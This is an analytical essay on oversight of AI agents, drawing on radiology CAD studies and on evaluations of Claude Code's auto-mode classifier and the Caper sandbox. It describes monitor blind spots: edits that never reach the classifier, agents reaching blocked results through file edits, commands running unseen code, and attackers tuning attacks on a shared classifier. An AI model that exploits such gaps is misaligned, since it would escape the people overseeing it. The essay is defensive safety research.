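Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks the areas of a medical image most likely to contain a cancer. Kunar cites an estimate that CAD costs more than $400 million a year, and several studies that found it did little to improve cancer detection.

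One reason is that the marks draw attention away from the rest of the image. In 2012 Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked people's eyes as they searched with and without CAD. Ridley reports in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that people with CAD searched less of the image and spent much more of their time on the marked areas. They found more of the marked targets but fewer of the unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

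Whether marks help overall depends on how many targets the software marks:

catch rate = share marked × catch rate for marked targets + share unmarked × catch rate for unmarked targets

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of faults without help. When software marks some of the faults, the reviewer catches 90% of those but only 50% of the rest. Software that marks 80% of the faults then raises the overall catch rate to 82%, while software that marks 30% lowers it to 62%.

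Kunar tested whether the timing of the marks matters. In each of two experiments, 20 young volunteers with no medical training looked for cancers in 1,000 mammograms per condition, 100 of which contained one. The software marked the cancer correctly on 60 of those 100 images, marked the wrong place on 20, and left the other 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the cancer-free images.

| Experiment | When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
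|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| First | After a first answer, if requested | 32% | 17% |
| Second | With the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second | After a first answer, always | 21% | No significant difference |

Optional marks did little good because participants asked for them on only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. Always showing the marks after a first answer worked best, but participants then missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the marks appeared from the start, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

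The overall rates imply that, with immediate marks, participants missed 40% to 64% of the cancers that the software had not marked correctly, depending on how Kunar averaged the three kinds of image. With delayed marks, they missed 26% to 36%. On these figures, immediate marks would lead to fewer misses overall only if the software correctly marked more than about 75% to 85% of cancers. This assumes that people would not rely more heavily on more accurate software.

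Participants gave their first answers in about 1.3 seconds on average and their second in half a second, so the percentages probably don't apply to radiologists. People may also search less thoroughly when they know that software will check the image afterwards. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which they did, though in her own experiment the delayed marks still gave better results. *The message matters*, a later study of simple "cancer present" messages, cites a finding that people searched more thoroughly when told the software was less accurate.

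A tool for reviewing an agent's work could use the delayed arrangement by prompting reviewers for a provisional verdict before it highlights suspicious lines. It would have to show the highlights every time, since reviewers might seldom ask for them.

### Software that decides how much people read

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

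Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted "interval cancers", which are cancers that a screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The oncology news site ecancer gives the numbers of cancers found at screening, and Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the workload.

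| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists therefore did 44% less reading and found more cancers without raising more false alarms. This is much better evidence than the experiments with untrained volunteers, because it comes from real patients, among whom cancer was as rare as usual.

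The effect on missed cancers is less certain. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did.

The higher share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless the groups differed by chance, most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been found within two years. Finding them early may have helped those women, but some of the cancers might never have harmed them. The AI group's share found at screening would still have been higher, at 78%, if it had had the same 93 interval cancers as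 the other group.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from sending the riskiest mammograms to two people. At least one radiologist also read every case, and ecancer reports that the first author does not think the results support replacing health professionals. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.04.

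A company could sort agents' work in the same way, but it would be harder to tell whether the sorting worked. Breast cancers are usually found eventually, so researchers could count the ones that screening had missed, but a silent defect or data leak may never be discovered.

### How an automated check on actions works

Claude Code's auto mode takes most of the routine decisions away from people. Anthropic describes three routes for an action:

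- Reading and searching files needs no check. Neither do actions covered by the user's own allow rules, except rules broad enough to permit almost any code, which auto mode ignores.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier, which allows or blocks it.

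The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action was safe. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and contents made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

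Leaving them out can deprive the classifier of information it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It should treat an action as authorised only if the user has approved that specific action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't permit the agent to delete copies on a shared server. By default, the classifier should never approve sending secrets or private code outside, even if the user asks.

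The check has two stages. A quick first pass leans toward blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms, but it can't recover anything the first pass missed, and it releases some dangerous actions that the first pass caught. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The same kind of mistake by a radiologist would count as a decision error, and drawing more attention to the dangerous command would not fix it.

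When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval, or ends the session if no user is present. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, reaching 20 blocks would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions, so a person will mostly take over when an agent keeps attempting actions the classifier blocks. The software does not ask a person to review dangerous actions that the classifier allows.

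### Where the check fails

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and withheld others. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to the withheld attacks, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

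Auto mode missed far more in an independent benchmark. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for operations work such as clearing out old files. In each, the user's aim was clear but the target, the scale or the risk was ambiguous. The agent took 253 actions that changed something while attempting these requests, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

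Part of the problem was that the classifier never received edits inside the project, which made up about 37% of the actions. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited a file to get the same result. On clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 93% of the dangerous actions.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did receive. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. A stricter or more lenient setting could not have fixed this, because the classifier could not usefully tell the dangerous actions from the safe ones.

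Ji and colleagues chose difficult requests on purpose and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They also tested auto mode in April 2026, before Anthropic announced the improvements made with Apollo. A careful person who saw only the same ambiguous request might do badly too. But the user who wrote the request knows which files they meant, so asking the user could help a great deal in these cases.

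A command can also run code that the classifier hasn't seen. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which follows instructions in a project file. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace without network access. An AI model then reads a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted, and decides whether to keep or undo the result.

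The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When Claude Code ran with its usual auto mode checks, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced those checks. Both used the same OpenAI model to judge the actions, so the 62.7% figure is not the rate for Anthropic's own classifier.

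Results on the safe twins show why the report helped. A model that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the twins without the report and only 1.0% with it. Asking the model to predict a command's effects reduced the harm about as much as observing them, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Without the report, the model could make up for the missing information only by being so cautious that it raised very many false alarms.

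A trial run can't reveal everything, because a tool might behave differently the second time or detect that it is in a test. Caper also can't undo effects outside the sealed copy, so it would have been of limited use to Alexey Grigorev, whose command deleted a database on Amazon's servers.

### When the monitor has a narrow question

AI monitors may also omit hazards that they would report if asked a broader question. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung that was pressing on the heart. When told to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they often left it out:

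| Model | Cases in which it reported the second finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

None of the models mentioned the life-threatening condition when told to report only the nodule, but this shows little more than that they followed the instruction. Their responses to the request for a work-up are more informative, because a doctor who noticed such a condition while examining a nodule would be expected to mention it.

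Shin also added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, though it reported the star in nearly all cases when asked to describe everything it saw. The two Claude models mentioned the star about half the time while counting.

The models' reports resemble those of viewers in the gorilla experiments, but this doesn't show that the models failed to process the second finding, and Shin does not claim that they have human attention. He argues that the objection about obedience applies to people too, since viewers missed the gorilla because someone had told them to count passes. That is a fair reply, but a person who failed to see the gorilla can't report it later, whereas a model can examine the same text again to answer a different question.

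In a small test, a separate model with an open-ended instruction to criticise the first model's answer recovered every omitted finding in 24 cases. A perfect score on 24 cases is still compatible with a miss rate of around 12%. Several of the models are also old, and one leading model among the seven in the wider study reliably reported dangers whatever the task. The results are therefore a reason to test monitors with hazards outside their instructions, but they can't be used to estimate how often current monitors omit such hazards.

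A model asked only whether the sales-report script's totals are correct might not mention that the script secretly uploads customer data. The reviewer could ask a second model what the script does that nobody requested. This question would probably produce more false alarms, so somebody would have to measure those as well.

### Two filters with the same gap

When a monitor leaves something out of its report, the person reviewing the report can miss it too. Shin describes this as two attention gates in series. He cites an experiment in which doctors given inaccurate advice on chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether the advice supposedly came from software or from a colleague. Automation complacency could make this worse if people look less closely at whatever the monitor has passed.

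Even two attentive filters can share a gap if they examine the same material. Suppose an agent makes 100 faults. Eighty are visible in the text of a command, and 20 are in a file that the command runs. A classifier that reads only the text catches 95% of the visible faults and none of the hidden ones, so it misses 24. The benefit of a second check depends on what it examines:

| Second check | Faults that both miss |
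|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| A person reads the same text and catches 50% of visible faults and 5% of hidden ones | 21 |
| A more careful person reads the same text and catches 90% of visible faults and 5% of hidden ones | about 19 |
| Software examines the effects and catches 50% of hidden faults and no visible ones | 14 |

The last check finds only 10 of the 100 faults on its own, far fewer than either person, but it adds the most because it finds faults the classifier can't detect. These figures are invented, and real gaps will overlap less neatly, but the example suggests that an organisation should find out which faults its monitor misses before deciding what people should read.

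### Changing what the person is asked

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that most agent software serves the agent's needs rather than the overseer's thinking. It interrupts when the agent needs permission and shows whatever the agent produces. They also argue that long use of such systems weakens the judgement and skill that oversight requires, and they want developers to give overseers' needs as much weight as agents' abilities.

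Mitchell and colleagues' argument that current tools serve overseers badly fits the evidence on permission prompts. The evidence that overseeing agents damages people's abilities is weaker. It comes partly from developers' accounts of their experience and from a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether people became worse at catching an agent's faults. For AI agents, most of the designs they list are still proposals, though researchers have tested some of the ideas in other settings.

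Users already commonly approve a plan instead of each command. They reject far more plans than commands, but that doesn't show how many faulty plans they catch. A plan also omits details that only emerge during the work, yet Mitchell and colleagues note that developers often treat it as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. A plan that includes the step "run the deployment tool" looks the same whether or not the tool also overwrites the source code. A related proposal is for the agent to finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they relate.

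Another option is to pause the agent only for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 0.8% are irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated for its public API. The overseer then sees 80 prompts. If 10 actions are harmful and five of those are irreversible, one prompt in 16 is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 if every action produced a prompt. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so the overseer should catch a larger share of the harmful actions shown among the 80 prompts.

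That prediction still needs to be tested with users. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since participants in Yan's experiment were no stricter when they had somewhat fewer prompts. The design also depends on recognising which actions are irreversible, so an agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy won't ask for permission. *DelegationBench* (2026) measures whether agents ask for permission too rarely or too often by comparing them with human judgements, but it doesn't test whether people give good answers when asked.

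Linking summaries to the raw record could make them more trustworthy. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking an agent's account of its work against the log of what it did. Caper's reports don't depend on the agent's word, because software builds them from observed events and lists the files and processes behind each one. In one set of tests, the typical report was about 900 characters long, while the raw record was nearly 70 times as long. People could read reports that short, but only AI models used them in *Shall We Approve?*, so we don't know whether people would decide equally well with them. Reading hundreds of short reports could also become as tiresome as answering hundreds of prompts.

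Other designs prompt reviewers for evidence that could prove the work wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. Such questions address the most common failure in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where many participants never tested a specific risk. A more concrete question, such as "Which requirement has no test yet?", might work better for code. Using these questions to review agents' work is still only a proposal. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance. Reviewers in a hurry could also paste in an answer that the agent wrote.

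Researchers have also asked people to commit to a judgement before they see the software's. This reduced misses in Kunar's second experiment. But the analysts in Anthropic's trial often switched sides when the agent disagreed, even if they had already made a choice. Recording a first judgement would at least show how often this happens.

### Should people stop approving routine actions?

The case for leaving routine approval to software rests on measured catch rates. In a controlled comparison, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers refused 13.6%. Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions. None succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with no permission checks. Nearly all the protection therefore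 came from the models themselves, which makes the result weaker evidence for automated approval. An automated reviewer had a clearer benefit for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where it reduced successful attacks from 19% to 5.8%.

Whether auto mode is an improvement also depends on what the user would do without it. Anthropic acknowledges that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, but it is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise turn the checks off.

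Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who step back could lose the skill to intervene, and they recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The concern is serious, but it is a weak argument for keeping routine approval prompts, because someone who approves a command after a one-second glance gets very little practice in judging commands. Developers probably lose more skill by no longer writing the code, which happens no matter who approves the commands.

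The user's loss of understanding is a better reason for caution. Prompts keep an attentive user informed about what the agent is doing, and without that information the user may lack the context to judge the rare action that needs a decision. A short report after each stage might preserve that understanding with fewer interruptions, but someone would have to test whether people read it.

The most serious objection is that many users depend on one monitor. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the standard starting mode on every plan, so a blind spot in its classifier can affect many users at once. Suppose the agents of 1,000 companies attempt the same dangerous command. If each company has a person who refuses it with a probability of 13.6%, about 864 companies are harmed, but the 136 people who refuse could warn the others. If all the companies instead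 use one classifier that behaves identically everywhere, it might have an 89% chance of stopping the command at every company and an 11% chance of stopping it at none. On average, only 110 companies are harmed, but when the classifier fails, all 1,000 are harmed and there may be no early warning because nobody refused the command.

Real classifiers will vary more than this because they receive different conversations. But an attacker could try many versions of an attack on a widely used classifier and then choose one that works.

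On balance, the evidence favours taking people out of routine approval, provided that they still review high-stakes changes and an automated classifier covers the rest. The classifier also needs checking, so a company that makes this change should spend some of the time it saves reviewing a random sample of what the classifier allowed and of the file edits that never reached it.
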